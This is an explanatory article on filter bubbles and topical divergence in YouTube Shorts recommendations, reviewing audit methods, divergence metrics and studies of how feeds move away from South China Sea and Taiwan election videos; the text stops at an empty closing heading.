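# Filter bubbles and topical divergence in video recommendations on politically sensitive subjects

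## What is a filter bubble, and how does a video platform choose the next video?

Video platforms such as YouTube and TikTok hold far more material than anyone could browse, so much of what people watch there comes through a recommender, the software that selects and orders the videos a platform offers a viewer. Since about 2011, critics have worried that recommenders confine people to what they already like or believe. More recent research suggests that recommendations starting from a politically sensitive subject may move away from it within a few steps, which seems like the opposite effect. Many papers call this movement drift, though topical divergence is a more exact name.

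Before counting anything, a researcher has to decide which videos are on the same subject, and two careful people could decide differently. For example, a viewer might watch a short video of a Chinese coast guard ship firing a water cannon at a Philippine supply boat in the South China Sea, then swipe to the next video. Footage of the same incident from another boat would clearly be on the subject, and a cat video clearly wouldn't. It is harder to classify a video about the Chinese navy, Taiwan, fishing off Palawan, or a diving holiday on the same coast.

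The South China Sea dispute is over islands, reefs and the waters around them. China claims most of the sea, marked on its maps with a dashed line, and Taiwan makes much the same claim. Vietnam claims the Paracel and Spratly islands. The Philippines, Malaysia and Brunei claim parts of the Spratlys or waters near their own coasts, and Indonesia objects that China's line cuts into Indonesian waters off the Natuna islands. The Philippines brought a case under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, and in 2016 a tribunal in The Hague found no legal basis for China's claim to historic rights over resources inside the line, a ruling that China rejects.

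### Topic, framing and stance

Topic, framing and stance can each change from one video to the next. Topic is what the video is about. Framing is which aspects of a subject the video stresses and how it portrays them. For example, an editor could present the water-cannon clip as a breach of maritime law, a move in a contest between navies, or a story about a frightened crew. Stance is the side the video takes on the contested question, in this case whose waters these are.

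One of these properties can easily change without the others. For example, a Chinese state broadcaster's report on the same incident keeps the topic but reverses the stance, while a Manila commentator's video about Chinese trade pressure changes the topic but stays on the same national side. A study that scores only topic would record no change for the broadcaster's report and a large change for the commentator's video, but a viewer worried about one-sidedness would probably consider the broadcaster's report the larger change.

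### What Pariser claimed

The internet activist Eli Pariser coined the term "filter bubble". In *Cause for Concern*, an extract from his 2011 book *The Filter Bubble*, he described personalising software as "prediction engines" that extrapolate from what a person has done and what similar people like. Together, these engines create "a unique universe of information for each of us". Pariser acknowledged that people had always picked media to suit themselves, but he thought three things were new. Each person is alone in the bubble, whereas even a golf channel has other viewers. The bubble is invisible, because the company does not disclose who it thinks you are. And nobody chooses to enter it, while someone who turns on Fox News has chosen a filter and can guess at its slant.

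A filter bubble, in the usual modern sense, is a state in which personalised selection keeps showing a person what matches their past choices or views. Pariser worried that people in one would see less of opposing views and less of some topics. In his 2011 TED talk, *Beware online "filter bubbles"*, he illustrated the first worry with his Facebook feed, where conservative friends vanished because he clicked more often on what liberal friends posted. He illustrated the second by asking friends to search Google for "Egypt" during the protests there. One friend's first page of results was full of the protests, and another's did not mention them. Later in the talk he warned that filters which go mainly by what people click on first could leave them surrounded by "information junk food". He made a similar point in an interview for The Marginalian's *The Filter Bubble* (2011), saying that what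 people will click on (he listed sex, gossip and matters of personal relevance) differs from what they need to know.

This second worry gets less attention than the first, but it matters here. A feed that follows a South China Sea clip with comedy because the viewer usually watches comedy is a fair example of what Pariser feared. His evidence for it was slight, since two contrasting screenshots from a group of friends are little basis for judging how often this happens.

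The filter bubble is often confused with the echo chamber, a closed media space that amplifies the messages inside it and shields them from rebuttal. People may build an echo chamber for themselves by choosing partisan sources, whereas the Reuters Institute's 2022 literature review, *Echo chambers, filter bubbles, and polarisation*, defines a filter bubble as an echo chamber that ranking algorithms produce without any active choice by the person in it. The review found no support for the filter-bubble hypothesis in studies of news use. It also explains that studies of a single platform cannot establish that anyone lives in an echo chamber, because someone who sees one side on YouTube may hear the other on the evening news. *A Systematic Review of Echo Chamber Research* (Hartmann, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which covered 129 studies, noted that the literature uses the two terms interchangeably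 and used "echo chamber" for both. It also listed short-video platforms among the settings that researchers had neglected.

The other related concept is the path towards extreme content, popularly called the "rabbit hole". The claim is that each recommended video takes a somewhat harder line than the one before, so the viewer ends up far from the starting point, possibly without the topic ever changing. A filter bubble doesn't require this shift and could keep a person at a mild opinion for years.

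### Too little change, or too much

Recommendations can form a filter bubble and still show topical divergence, because the two are judged against different starting points. In a filter bubble, the topics of recommended videos change too little from what the viewer has watched before. Topical divergence means that they change a great deal from the topic of the seed video, the one at which a study starts collecting recommendations.

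Suppose a friend sends the water-cannon clip to someone who usually watches stand-up comedy. She watches it, swipes, and gets stand-up. The feed has immediately left the subject of the seed clip, but it has hardly moved from her viewing history. If a retired naval officer opens the same clip and gets more warships, the feed hasn't diverged, but the officer is arguably in a bubble. A viewer can also experience divergence and a bubble at the same time, if the feed goes from the South China Sea to Taiwan to tariffs while every speaker argues for the same government.

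The different standards of comparison also affect what a study can test. Many researchers use anonymous sessions, which start with no login, cookies or viewing history for the recommendations to match. Divergence in such a session helps show how the recommender behaves by default, but it is weak evidence against filter bubbles.

### From billions of videos to one

YouTube and its owner, Google, have published some details of their recommender in papers and posts. *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington et al., 2016) describes a two-stage system that selects candidate videos and then ranks them, a basic outline that has lasted a decade.

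*Deep neural networks for YouTube recommendations* (2016), a summary from The Morning Paper, describes how the first stage of YouTube's system cut millions of videos down to hundreds. The system represented each video as an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that similar videos lie close together. It averaged the embeddings of the videos a person had watched and added their searches, location and demographic data. It then passed all this through a neural network and fetched the videos whose embeddings were nearest to the output.

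The second stage scored each candidate by expected watch time, because ranking by clicks had rewarded misleading titles. The engineers used a weighted form of logistic regression, a standard method for estimating the odds of an event. Each showing that led to a click was weighted by the time watched, and each showing without a click counted once. Suppose YouTube shows a video 1,000 times, and 20 people click and watch for five minutes each. The clicks have a total weight of 100 and the other showings a total weight of 980, so the model learns odds of 100/980, or about 0.10. The true average is 100 minutes over 1,000 showings, which is also 0.10 minutes. As long as clicks are rare, the odds are therefore a good estimate of the minutes watched per showing. YouTube sorted the candidates by this estimate, showed the top ones, recorded what people did, and trained the model on that data.

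No step in this procedure checks whether the next video shares a subject with the last. Subject matters to the extent that it helps predict what people will watch, which it often does, but other things help too. In an older blog post, YouTube explained that a tennis fan may be recommended jazz, without ever having watched any, if other people who like the same tennis videos also enjoy jazz. YouTube added that news may work differently, because it promotes sources it rates as authoritative. Even so, its example of what might follow a video about COVID-19 vaccines includes a comedy sketch and a talk about Super Mario, which it presents as helpful variety. Some movement away from a serious subject is therefore intended. YouTube's current guide for creators still lists "viewers of video A also watched video B" among the things its system learns from.

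The ranking stage has come to predict more things over the years. According to YouTube's post, the company added watch time in 2012, which immediately reduced views by 20%. The post also describes surveys in which viewers rate a video from one to five stars. YouTube counts only time spent on videos with four or five stars as "valued", and it uses a model to predict the ratings of everyone who did not answer. *Recommending What Video to Watch Next* (Kumthekar, Nath and colleagues, 2019) describes a ranker that had to balance several competing objectives.

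Candidate selection has changed more. *PLUM* (He, Heldt and colleagues, 2025) describes a version that YouTube now runs for long videos and for Shorts, its short vertical format. It adapts a language model from Google's Gemini family to generate the code of a suitable next video, much as a chatbot generates the next word. The code, called a "Semantic ID", condenses the video's content, and training makes the codes more alike for videos that people often watch in the same sequence. Two videos can therefore have similar codes because their content is similar or because they share an audience. In one of the team's studies, the input included roughly the 100 most recent watches, along with facts about the user and the video now playing, so a single clip about the South China Sea watched last week would be one entry among about 100.

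The new model also draws on more videos, with 95% of its showings spread across 13 times as many different Shorts as the older model's and 2.6 times as many long videos. That should make recommendations across the platform less concentrated on a few hits, though it doesn't show how varied any one person's feed is. YouTube added the model's suggestions to the existing pool, so the older selectors may still be in use. Even so, audits (studies that test a recommender from outside) that collected their data before the change tested a different mix of suggestions.

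The latest account of how YouTube scores Shorts is *Mend the Measurement Gap* (Chang, Montazer and colleagues, September 2026). It starts from the problem that watch time is an ambiguous sign of preference. Twenty seconds may be all of one video but a fraction of another, and a person may watch a clip through because they enjoy it or because they aren't paying attention. The paper's model predicts watch time, completion, likes, shares, dislikes and survey answers, and splits each prediction into two parts. The first is what would be expected from the video's length, the session and the user's habits. The model treats the rest as evidence of preference and sorts it into how much the person consumes, how actively they respond, and whether the response is favourable. The final score leaves out how actively they respond, since a person may respond actively because they are annoyed. In a 14-day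 experiment, the change raised YouTube's main measure of viewer enjoyment by 2.67%.

For a political clip, this seems better than raw watch time, but the ambiguity remains. If someone watches the water cannon to the end in alarm, presses nothing and hopes never to see another such video, the system records a completed view and very little else.

Whatever viewers do next becomes training data. He and colleagues report that their model trains on about 250 million examples a day. Recommendations could narrow at this step, because people can respond only to what the platform has shown them. Ranganathan, Moore and colleagues (2026) write in *Breaking the Loop* that continuously trained music recommenders fall into feedback loops in which items people have already played dominate. Their experiments were on YouTube Music, where replaying a favourite is normal, so the effect may well be weaker for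 video. Still, Google's own staff are describing a tendency towards repetition, although the company's video recommender also has a documented route from tennis to jazz.

### Swiped feeds and sidebars

The influence of the seed video depends on where the viewer is on the platform. According to YouTube's help page on recommendations, the video now playing is the main signal for "Up next", the list of suggestions beside or below an ordinary video, while the homepage relies mainly on watch history. YouTube describes the Shorts feed there as a personalised stream of what it thinks the viewer wants next, but does not name a main signal.

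Viewers also have less choice in a swiped feed than in a sidebar. A sidebar lists videos, and none plays until the viewer clicks one or autoplay starts one. In a swiped feed, the platform picks and starts each video, and the viewer decides only how long to stay and whether to react. This is closer to the condition Pariser described, in which nobody chooses what comes through the filter. It also makes divergence matter more. A person whose sidebar holds nineteen comedy clips and one report on the Spratlys can still click on the report, but in a feed the same report might be twenty swipes away. For researchers, the order of videos in a feed is much closer to what viewers see than the path traced by always following the top sidebar suggestion, which many viewers would not take.

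## How do researchers measure whether recommendations leave a topic?

Researchers outside a platform can rarely read its code. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) notes that the vast majority of audits infer an algorithm's behaviour from its outputs, which reveals little about the mechanism. Audits of topical divergence differ mainly in what viewing history is available to the recommender and who picks the next video.

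### Chains from anonymous sessions

The simplest design starts from one video, the seed, in an anonymous session and follows the recommendation chain, the sequence of videos reached from it. For *Investigating Algorithmic Bias in YouTube Shorts*, Cakmak, Agarwal and Poudel (2025) opened each of 4,542 seed videos in a fresh browser and used a script to scroll through the next 50 videos. They did this three times per seed, watching each video for 3, 15 or up to 60 seconds, and collected 685,842 videos in all.

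Nobody chooses anything in these sessions, so a viewer's clicks can't explain any movement away from the topic. However, the design can't show whether a real viewer would have left the topic sooner, and the recommender's defaults still reflect what earlier viewers did. Trending videos, time of day and regional popularity can also affect the results. Dagtas, Cakmak and Agarwal (2025), who used a similar design in *Simulating User Watch-Time to Investigate Bias in YouTube Shorts Recommendations*, acknowledge that they did not control for these influences. Advertisements also appeared in some of the chains that Cakmak and colleagues collected, especially after the tenth video in the 60-second sessions, and an auditor who counts them as recommendations will overstate divergence.

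### Sock puppets with a history

A sock puppet is an automated account that imitates a user with chosen interests. The researcher has it watch a set of training videos, then opens a seed video and records the recommendations that follow. The researcher can then compare two puppets with different training and the same seed to see how much watch history affects the recommendations.

In *How Audit Methods Impact Our Understanding of YouTube's Recommendation Systems*, Chandio, Dar and Nithyanand (2024) ran this comparison on ordinary YouTube. They trained puppets on 32 videos, either fringe or mainstream, and followed the recommendations to a depth of 10. Identical accounts don't receive identical recommendations, so the team also ran matched copies and counted a difference only if it exceeded the variation among the copies. Changing the single seed video generally altered the recommendations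 more than changing all 32 training videos. At least for sidebar recommendations, an audit that starts from one clip about the South China Sea may therefore mostly measure the effect of that clip.

They also found no detectable difference between logged-in accounts and browsers that only kept YouTube's cookies, or between puppets that watched 10% and 25% of each training video. Using cookies alone and watching less of each video would make studies easier to run, but each comparison used only four sets of recommendations per setting, which is weak evidence that the settings don't matter. Depth made a clear difference, so a study that stops at depth 10 and one that continues to depth 50 could reach different conclusions about the same recommender.

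Scripted sock-puppet accounts behave more predictably than people do. In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) had a language model run 1,120 accounts on X, reading each post and deciding how to react as one of 14 personas. Accounts with the same persona followed the same instructions, so the researchers could change only the age, gender or location that X could see. The model may imitate people badly, but it does so in the same way in every condition, so the team expects any bias to cancel out of the comparison.

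*The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026) observes that existing audits lean towards Western countries, especially the US, and English-language data. Audits with this bias could miss many of the most relevant feeds in a dispute among China, Vietnam and the Philippines.

### Real people's histories

Some researchers ask volunteers for their viewing records instead of inventing viewers' interests. For *SILC* (2026), a study of how to deliver short videos efficiently, 100 TikTok users donated histories that listed each video they had seen, when, and for how long. The users watched an average of 332 videos a day. Such records show what happened in real feeds, but can't by themselves separate the recommender's effect from the viewer's choices. If a feed moves from the South China Sea to comedy, the platform may have dropped the subject on its own, or it may have responded to the viewer skipping videos about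 it.

It helps to know how people reached each video. In *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users*, Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2022) paired survey answers with behavioural data from 1,181 people, and could distinguish videos reached through recommendations from those reached through subscriptions or links on other websites.

Researchers can also use real people's accounts, with their existing histories, but dictate which recommendations they click. Brookings' *Echo chambers, rabbit holes, and ideological bias* describes a study in which 527 YouTube users installed a browser plug-in and started from an assigned video. For 20 steps, each user clicked the recommendation at the same assigned position in the list, such as the third. Because participants didn't choose which videos to click, their tastes could affect the results only through the histories already on their accounts.

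Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, compared the videos a person chose with those YouTube recommended. Four bots watched the same 60 videos from a real person's history. One bot then watched the person's next 60 videos, while the other three repeatedly followed the top sidebar recommendation, a random sidebar recommendation and a random homepage recommendation, respectively. Because all four bots had given YouTube the same history, the difference in partisanship between the first bot's later videos and the others' estimates the effect of the person's own choices. The same comparison would work for relevance to a territorial dispute.

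This comes close to separating the two influences, but the person's real path probably included videos that YouTube had recommended, so it doesn't reflect preference alone. The histories came only from desktop computers, and the bots compressed several months of activity into two or three days. In test runs, the team found that logged-out browsing behaved differently from logged-in accounts, which seems to conflict with the result from Chandio and colleagues.

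*The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems* (Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West, 2023) suggests why bots and real users' records can give different results. The paper simulates a recommender that suggests items similar users have consumed. Niche topics took up a growing share of its suggestions when simulated users picked from them at random. When users picked according to taste, they rarely chose niche items that didn't appeal to them, and the recommender did not amplify those topics. The model is deliberately simple and shows only that this could happen, but it is a good reason not to treat a chain of recommendations as a typical viewer's session.

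### Randomised experiments

Random assignment is the cleanest way to separate the recommender's effect from the viewer's choices. In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a site that resembled YouTube and randomly assigned people to one of two recommenders. After each video, the first recommender offered three videos from the same political side and one from the opposing side, while the second offered two from each. Participants chose freely from the four. Because only chance decided which recommender a person got, a systematic difference between the groups is an effect of the recommender. Three of the team's four experiments, which had 8,883 participants in total, used this design.

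Participants used the researchers' altered recommendations for only 15 to 30 minutes, but a personalised feed can adapt to someone over years. Platforms could instead run experiments that randomise their real feeds. Morosini and colleagues consider this the strongest evidence available, but such experiments are rare and require the company's agreement.

### Adding up relevance along a chain

All of these designs except the experiments on attitudes produce lists of videos, which researchers have to turn into numbers. One way is to give each video a relevance score, which rates how closely it matches a stated subject. Dagtas and colleagues had GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, rate each title 2 for highly relevant, 1 for somewhat relevant and 0 for irrelevant. They then averaged the scores at each depth to produce a curve showing when relevance declines.

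The area under this curve adds the scores over the whole chain. If r₁ is the average score at depth 1, r₂ at depth 2, and so on, then

Area ≈ r₁ + r₂ + … + r₅₀

Fifty videos that all scored 2 would give an area near 100 (the exact maximum depends on how the calculation treats the ends of the curve). An area of 5 across fifty videos means an average score of about 0.1 per video. In a single chain, that could be five somewhat relevant videos in a row followed by no relevant ones, or one somewhat relevant video every ten swipes. These would feel quite different to a viewer, so the curve is worth checking as well as the area.

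Studies use different scales, so their scores need converting before comparison. Cakmak and colleagues scored videos from 0 to 3, then rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1. An average of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 2 would be 0.05 on the rescaled version. In both studies, the model compared each video with the general subject rather than the seed video, so a chain that went from a water-cannon clip to oil drilling off the Spratlys could score high throughout.

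### Spread and distance between embeddings

Embeddings avoid the need to name a subject. Cakmak and Agarwal (2025), in *A Keyframe-Based Approach for Auditing Bias in YouTube Shorts Recommendations*, extracted important frames from each video and had a language model caption them. They then used CLIP, a model that places images and text in a shared space, to turn both into embeddings. With n embeddings x₁ to xₙ, and x̄ as their average, two common measures of spread are

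Variance = (1/n) Σᵢ ‖xᵢ − x̄‖²

Average distance within the group = [2 / (n(n − 1))] Σᵢ<ⱼ ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖

The bars mean straight-line distance. Variance squares each video's distance from the centre, so a few outliers can raise it a lot, while the second measure averages the distance between every pair of videos.

Neither measures how far the recommendations have moved. If every chain that started with a video about the South China Sea led to nearly identical cat videos, the recommendations would have a tiny spread but would still have left the topic. A researcher also needs the distance between the seeds' centre and the recommendations' centre, or some other comparison of the two groups.

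Cakmak and Agarwal report average distances as high as 16.74, but they scaled their embeddings to length 1, and two such points can't be more than 2 apart. They probably measured the distances after using UMAP, a method that flattens embeddings into a map people can look at. UMAP keeps close neighbours together well but can distort longer distances, so these numbers are better for rough comparison than as exact measurements of divergence.

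### Comparing two mixes of videos

Researchers can also sort videos into categories and compare the mix among seeds with the mix among recommendations. The Jensen–Shannon divergence does this by measuring how far each mix is from the midpoint between them. For mixes P and Q, with midpoint M = ½(P + Q),

JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σᵢ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ/mᵢ) + ½ Σᵢ qᵢ log₂(qᵢ/mᵢ)

The result is in bits, from 0 for identical mixes to 1 for mixes with no category in common.

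Suppose the seed videos are 90% politics, 5% entertainment and 5% other, and the recommendations are 10% politics, 70% entertainment and 20% other. The midpoint between them is 50% politics, 37.5% entertainment and 12.5% other.

- For the seeds, the sum is 0.9 log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.05 log₂(0.05/0.125) + 0.05 log₂(0.05/0.375), or about 0.55.
- For the recommendations, it is 0.1 log₂(0.1/0.5) + 0.2 log₂(0.2/0.125) + 0.7 log₂(0.7/0.375), or about 0.53.

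The average is about 0.54 bits, a large difference. Some software reports the square root instead, which would be 0.74 here, so researchers need to state which measure they used.

This measure ignores how different the categories are from each other. If the recommendations were 70% other and 20% entertainment, the answer would still be 0.54. The Wasserstein distance takes this into account by asking how much work it would take to turn one mix into the other:

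W(P, Q) = minimum of Σᵢⱼ fᵢⱼ dᵢⱼ

Here fᵢⱼ is the share of videos moved from category i to category j, and dᵢⱼ is the distance between those categories. Suppose "other" is one step from politics and entertainment is two. Turning the seeds into the original recommendations means moving 15% of videos one step and 65% two steps, for a total of 0.15 + 1.30 = 1.45. If the shares of "other" and entertainment are swapped, the total is 0.95. These totals depend on the distances the researcher chooses.

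Distances between embeddings can be computed directly, but the Jensen–Shannon calculation requires dividing the space into regions or estimating how densely videos fill it. If the regions are very small, even similar groups of videos will barely overlap and the score will approach 1. Cakmak and Agarwal report a score of 0.889 for frames without explaining this step. They say in the text that it compares South China Sea videos with general content, but in the table caption that it compares seeds with recommendations, so the score is hard to interpret.

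Broad categories can also hide divergence, because a chain of recommendations that moves from the Spratlys to a US Senate race stays within politics. Relevance scores would detect that change. Some researchers also use Markov chains to estimate how likely each category is to follow another.

### How accurate are the labels?

Relevance scores and category shares both depend on a language model labelling the videos correctly. Cakmak and colleagues tested GPT-4o on six public datasets:

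| Label | Test material | GPT-4o accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Web passages paired with search queries (MS MARCO) | 80.5% |
| Relevance | Questions paired with Wikipedia sentences (WikiQA) | 77.0% |
| Topic | BBC News articles | 88.2% |
| Topic | HuffPost headlines | 82.1% |
| Emotion | Reddit comments (GoEmotions) | 61.5% |
| Emotion | Everyday conversations (DailyDialog) | 72.4% |

The averages are about 79% for relevance, 85% for topic and 67% for emotion, so claims about changes in emotional tone depend on the least reliable labels.

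The team chose these datasets because no labelled collection of Shorts existed, and acknowledges that they are not domain-specific. They are weak proxies for Shorts. Editors write headlines to tell readers what a story is about, but a Shorts title may be a joke, a string of hashtags or "wait for the end". Transcripts can contain song lyrics or filler, or be nearly empty because the clip has no speech. The relevance tests involve matching answers to questions, which is a different task from deciding whether a video about the Chinese navy is about the South China Sea. The emotion tests use Reddit text, and a user venting about their day is a poor model for a newsreader describing a collision at sea.

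Dagtas and colleagues checked 100 samples by hand and found over 85% agreement with GPT-4o. With a sample that small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from the high 70s to about 90%. They also don't break the figure down by score. If most of the sample was irrelevant, GPT-4o could have agreed with the checkers most of the time and still missed many of the relevant videos.

Cakmak and colleagues found relevance close to zero after the seed, so GPT-4o can't have often mistaken unrelated videos for relevant ones. The error rate of about 20% therefore doesn't mean that a fifth of the videos in a chain have wrong labels. Relevant videos that GPT-4o missed are a more serious concern. The researchers found their seeds by keyword search, so many seed titles probably name the dispute, whereas a recommended video about it might have a vague title. This could exaggerate the fall in relevance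 from depth 0 to depth 1, though it seems unlikely to explain a fall almost to zero.

Errors distort a comparison most when they are more common in one group than another. *Invisible to the Machine* (2026), an audit of AI restaurant recommendations, at first found that venues listed by outside data providers had 1.70 times the odds of being recommended. After the researchers corrected mistakes in matching venue names, the odds ratio fell to 0.84 and was no longer statistically significant. A video audit could have the same problem if its model missed relevant videos more often in Vietnamese than in English. Newer models would probably label videos better than GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, but researchers would still need a sample of Shorts labelled by people who know the dispute and its languages.

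## Do YouTube Shorts recommendations stay on a territorial dispute?

YouTube Shorts recommendations seem to leave a territorial dispute at the first swipe when YouTube has no data on the viewer. The main evidence is the July 2025 audit by Cakmak and colleagues. Of its 4,542 seed videos, 2,124 were about the South China Sea, 281 were about Taiwan's January 2024 presidential election, and 2,137 were general content from YouTube categories such as music, pets and gaming. A script followed three anonymous chains of 50 recommendations from each seed, with watch times of 3, 15 and up to 60 seconds.

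The team found its South China Sea seeds by searching for phrases it had drawn up with outside experts from De La Salle University in Manila, the National University of Singapore and the Atlantic Council, an American think tank. Some phrases were precise, such as "Scarborough Shoal standoff", but "China vs Philippines" would presumably also find basketball games. Few such videos can have ended up among the seeds, because the seeds scored medium or high for relevance. The phrases listed in the paper are all in English, so the results may not hold for Shorts in Vietnamese or Tagalog. For Taiwan, the team kept only Shorts published between 9 and 25 January 2024, which explains the small number of seeds.

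The total of 685,842 videos equals the number of places in the recommendation chains: 4,542 seeds, plus 50 recommendations from each at three watch times. A video that appeared in 200 chains would count 200 times, so the number of different videos could be much smaller. Counting this way is still sensible because it reflects what viewers would see.

### Relevance at the first recommendation

GPT-4o rated each title and transcript for relevance to the dispute or the election. Average relevance fell to almost zero at depth 1 for both subjects, whether the script played videos for 3, 15 or up to 60 seconds. Nearly all of the change happened in that one step, so "drift" is a misleading word for it because it suggests gradual movement.

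Cakmak and colleagues plot these averages without giving exact values, and a minority of chains could have stayed on the subject even if the average was near zero. Suppose that one in 20 of the South China Sea seeds, or about 106, led to a highly relevant video and the rest led to irrelevant ones. The average would be 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is hard to distinguish from zero on a graph but is probably far more than the share of South China Sea videos in a random selection of Shorts. The team could have checked this by scoring the general-content chains for relevance to the South China Sea, but it left them out of the relevance test because those videos have no single subject. We therefore can't tell whether the seed had a small influence on what came next or none.

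The agreement between results at the three watch times is also weaker evidence than it looks. Dagtas, Cakmak and Agarwal (2025), in *Efficient Data Retrieval and Comparative Bias Analysis of Recommendation Algorithms*, used the same three watch times and explain that YouTube loads recommendations as soon as a Short opens. If so, YouTube may have picked the first recommendation before the script's watch time on the seed could influence it. The chain had already left the subject by the point when watch time could make a difference.

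According to the same paper, its browsers connected from the United States. Cakmak and colleagues probably connected from there too. If so, their results describe what YouTube recommends to an anonymous viewer in the United States after a clip about the Spratlys, and a viewer in Manila might get different recommendations.

### What replaced the politics

GPT-4o also sorted the videos into politics, entertainment and other. The South China Sea seeds were mostly political, but entertainment dominated from depth 1 onwards. The Taiwan chains picked up more videos in the "other" category, though entertainment still made up the majority after the first recommendation. General content was mostly entertainment throughout, and its share of political videos fell from about 10% among the seeds to nearly zero.

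Cakmak and colleagues conclude that YouTube may be biased in how it handles politically sensitive content. The comparison with general content can't establish this, because general content had very little to move away from. Suppose YouTube shows every anonymous visitor a feed that is 80% entertainment and 1% politics, whatever they open first. If 90% of the South China Sea seeds and 10% of the general seeds are political, the share of politics will fall by 89 percentage points in the South China Sea chains and by nine in the general chains, even though the recommender treated both identically.

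YouTube may well have a default feed of this sort for new viewers. A regular user's watch history gives the recommender plenty to use, but in an anonymous session it would start with only a single clip and any data on the viewer's location and device. Recommending what most people enjoy is a reasonable policy in that case, and most people don't open Shorts to watch videos about maritime law.

A later audit from the same research centre, COSMOS, fits this explanation. For *The Role of YouTube Algorithms and Creator Patterns in Shaping Human Behavior*, researchers used an AI model to estimate how much physical energy the activities in 84,816 Shorts would take. The recommendations converged on moderate activity regardless of what the simulated viewer had watched first. Physical activity isn't a politically sensitive subject, so convergence from different starting points may be a general feature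 of Shorts recommendations.

The drop in political content in the general chains is more interesting than their overall stability. The team reads it as a sign of "systematic avoidance of political topics". It suggests that YouTube's default feed for viewers it doesn't know contains very little politics, but it doesn't show whether YouTube designed the feed that way or the feed reflects what people watch.

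### Watching everything for the same time

Within each session, the script watched every video for the same length of time, so it showed no preference among them. In the longest condition, it watched the seed video to the end or for a full minute, then did the same for each recommended video. If the first ten recommendations were comedy and sport, the recommender had one sign of interest in the South China Sea and ten of interest in other topics. In the 3-second condition, the script skipped the seed as quickly as everything else, which the recommender probably treated as a lack of interest in the dispute.

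A person who follows the dispute would behave differently, watching the coast guard footage and swiping past the dancing. The team writes that the recommender drops the original theme "even under full engagement", but they tested full engagement with every video in the chain. The results therefore can't rule out that watching videos about a territorial dispute brings more of them.

There is evidence that selective watching affects what Shorts recommends. For the master's thesis *Recommendation Systems of Short Video Platforms* at Delft University of Technology, Cosse (2024) built a bot that used a language model to decide which videos matched the interests of an invented 29-year-old man. When the bot skipped everything, about 25% of its recommendations matched. When it watched only the matching videos, around 70% of the most recent 100 recommendations matched. Liking the matching videos without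 watching them also increased the proportion, but only if the bot did it most of the time. Sharing or disliking videos made no clear difference.

These figures come from single runs, and chance clearly affected them. The bot that watched 75% of matching videos got slightly more relevant recommendations overall than the one that watched all of them (63.9% against 62.3%). A bigger problem for this question is that the invented man had broad interests, including technology, pets, cars and sport. A quarter of an unpersonalised feed already matched them, so the bot had plenty of chances to signal those interests by watching. Someone interested in the South China Sea might swipe through 50 videos without seeing one about it. In their watch-time simulation, Dagtas and colleagues did find that selective watching raised relevance only slightly for this subject.

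### More joy, more views and some advertisements

The tone of the videos also changed. GPT-4o labelled most of the South China Sea seeds neutral or angry, but at depth 1 the shares of both labels fell and the share of joyful videos rose markedly. The Taiwan seeds were largely neutral, with little anger, and the videos recommended from them were also more often joyful. General content was already mostly joyful or neutral and hardly changed. The companion paper on data retrieval applied a different model to titles and descriptions and found a similar pattern for Shorts, with the average anger score falling from about 0.3 to just under 0.2.

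Emotion labels were the least accurate of the three kinds, but two models agreed on the direction of the change, so the change itself is fairly believable. Cakmak and colleagues' inference that the platform prefers positive emotion is more doubtful, because a feed that moves from reports of a collision at sea to comedy will become more joyful even if the recommender ignores tone. A better test would hold the topic constant and compare how often YouTube recommends cheerful and angry political Shorts of similar popularity.

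Views, likes and comments jumped after the first recommendation and then levelled off. The team plotted them on a logarithmic scale, where each step up is a tenfold increase, so a rise that looks modest can be very large. The team interprets the jump as evidence of popularity bias, a recommender's tendency to favour videos that already have many views and likes.

This is plausible, but the way the team chose its seed videos would produce some of the jump anyway. A keyword search turns up obscure videos along with popular ones, whereas the videos YouTube recommends have usually reached many people already. View counts are also partly a result of past recommendations, so they are a poor guide to why YouTube recommended a video. The jump also occurred in the general-content chains, so it isn't specific to politics.

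In the longest condition, engagement began to rise and fall at regular intervals after about the tenth recommendation. The dips often coincided with advertisements. The companion paper found the same pattern and traced it to an advertisement in every fifth place. Its researchers confirmed this placement by watching Shorts themselves. Cakmak and colleagues suggest that YouTube times advertisements for moments when it already has a viewer's attention, possibly also to manage the emotional load of a session.

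A simpler explanation would be that the advertisements appear on a timer, since many services show them every few minutes. Fifty videos at 3 seconds each take two and a half minutes, while the longest sessions could last up to 50 minutes. Either way, the advertisements make the recommendations in the longest condition look more changeable than they were, which may be why the team says that longer viewing led to "more sustained drift". They don't change the main result. If advertisements filled a fifth of the places and all scored zero, removing them would raise average relevance by only a quarter, leaving it still close to zero.

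### A second measure, from thumbnails

As noted in the last section, GPT-4o might overlook relevant videos with vague titles. Analyzing thumbnails, the still images that represent videos, provides a partial check. In *Unpacking Algorithmic Bias in YouTube Shorts by Analyzing Thumbnails*, Cakmak and Agarwal (2025) started from 2,094 Shorts about the South China Sea and again followed the recommendations to a depth of 50 in anonymous sessions. Their first search had found only 1,210 suitable Shorts, so they added keywords. After removing videos that were no longer available, they had 100,300 thumbnails.

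GPT-4 Turbo described each thumbnail in response to the question "What's in the image?", and GPT-4o sorted the descriptions into 20 categories. News made up nearly 40% of the seeds and politics about 15%. Among the recommendations, news fell sharply and politics dropped below the chart's 1% cutoff. By depth 5, the thumbnails showed things like crafts, robots, video games, dancing, dogs and memes. A second model, Llama 3, spread the seeds more evenly across history, the military, news and politics, but its labels also shifted towards entertainment.

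This makes vague titles an unlikely explanation for the fall in relevance. If the recommended videos had still been about the dispute, but with titles too vague for GPT-4o to recognise the topic, many of their thumbnails should have shown ships, maps and flags.

Thumbnails are a crude measure of topic, however. One description in the paper, of fighter jets parked on an aircraft carrier, could fit a report on the Spratlys or a film about pilots. Cakmak and Agarwal had no comparison set of general content, and they left human checks of the descriptions for future work. It is also unclear how independent the two studies are, because their seeds came from similar searches and probably overlap, and a fault in the collection method could affect both.

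### Has anyone else found this?

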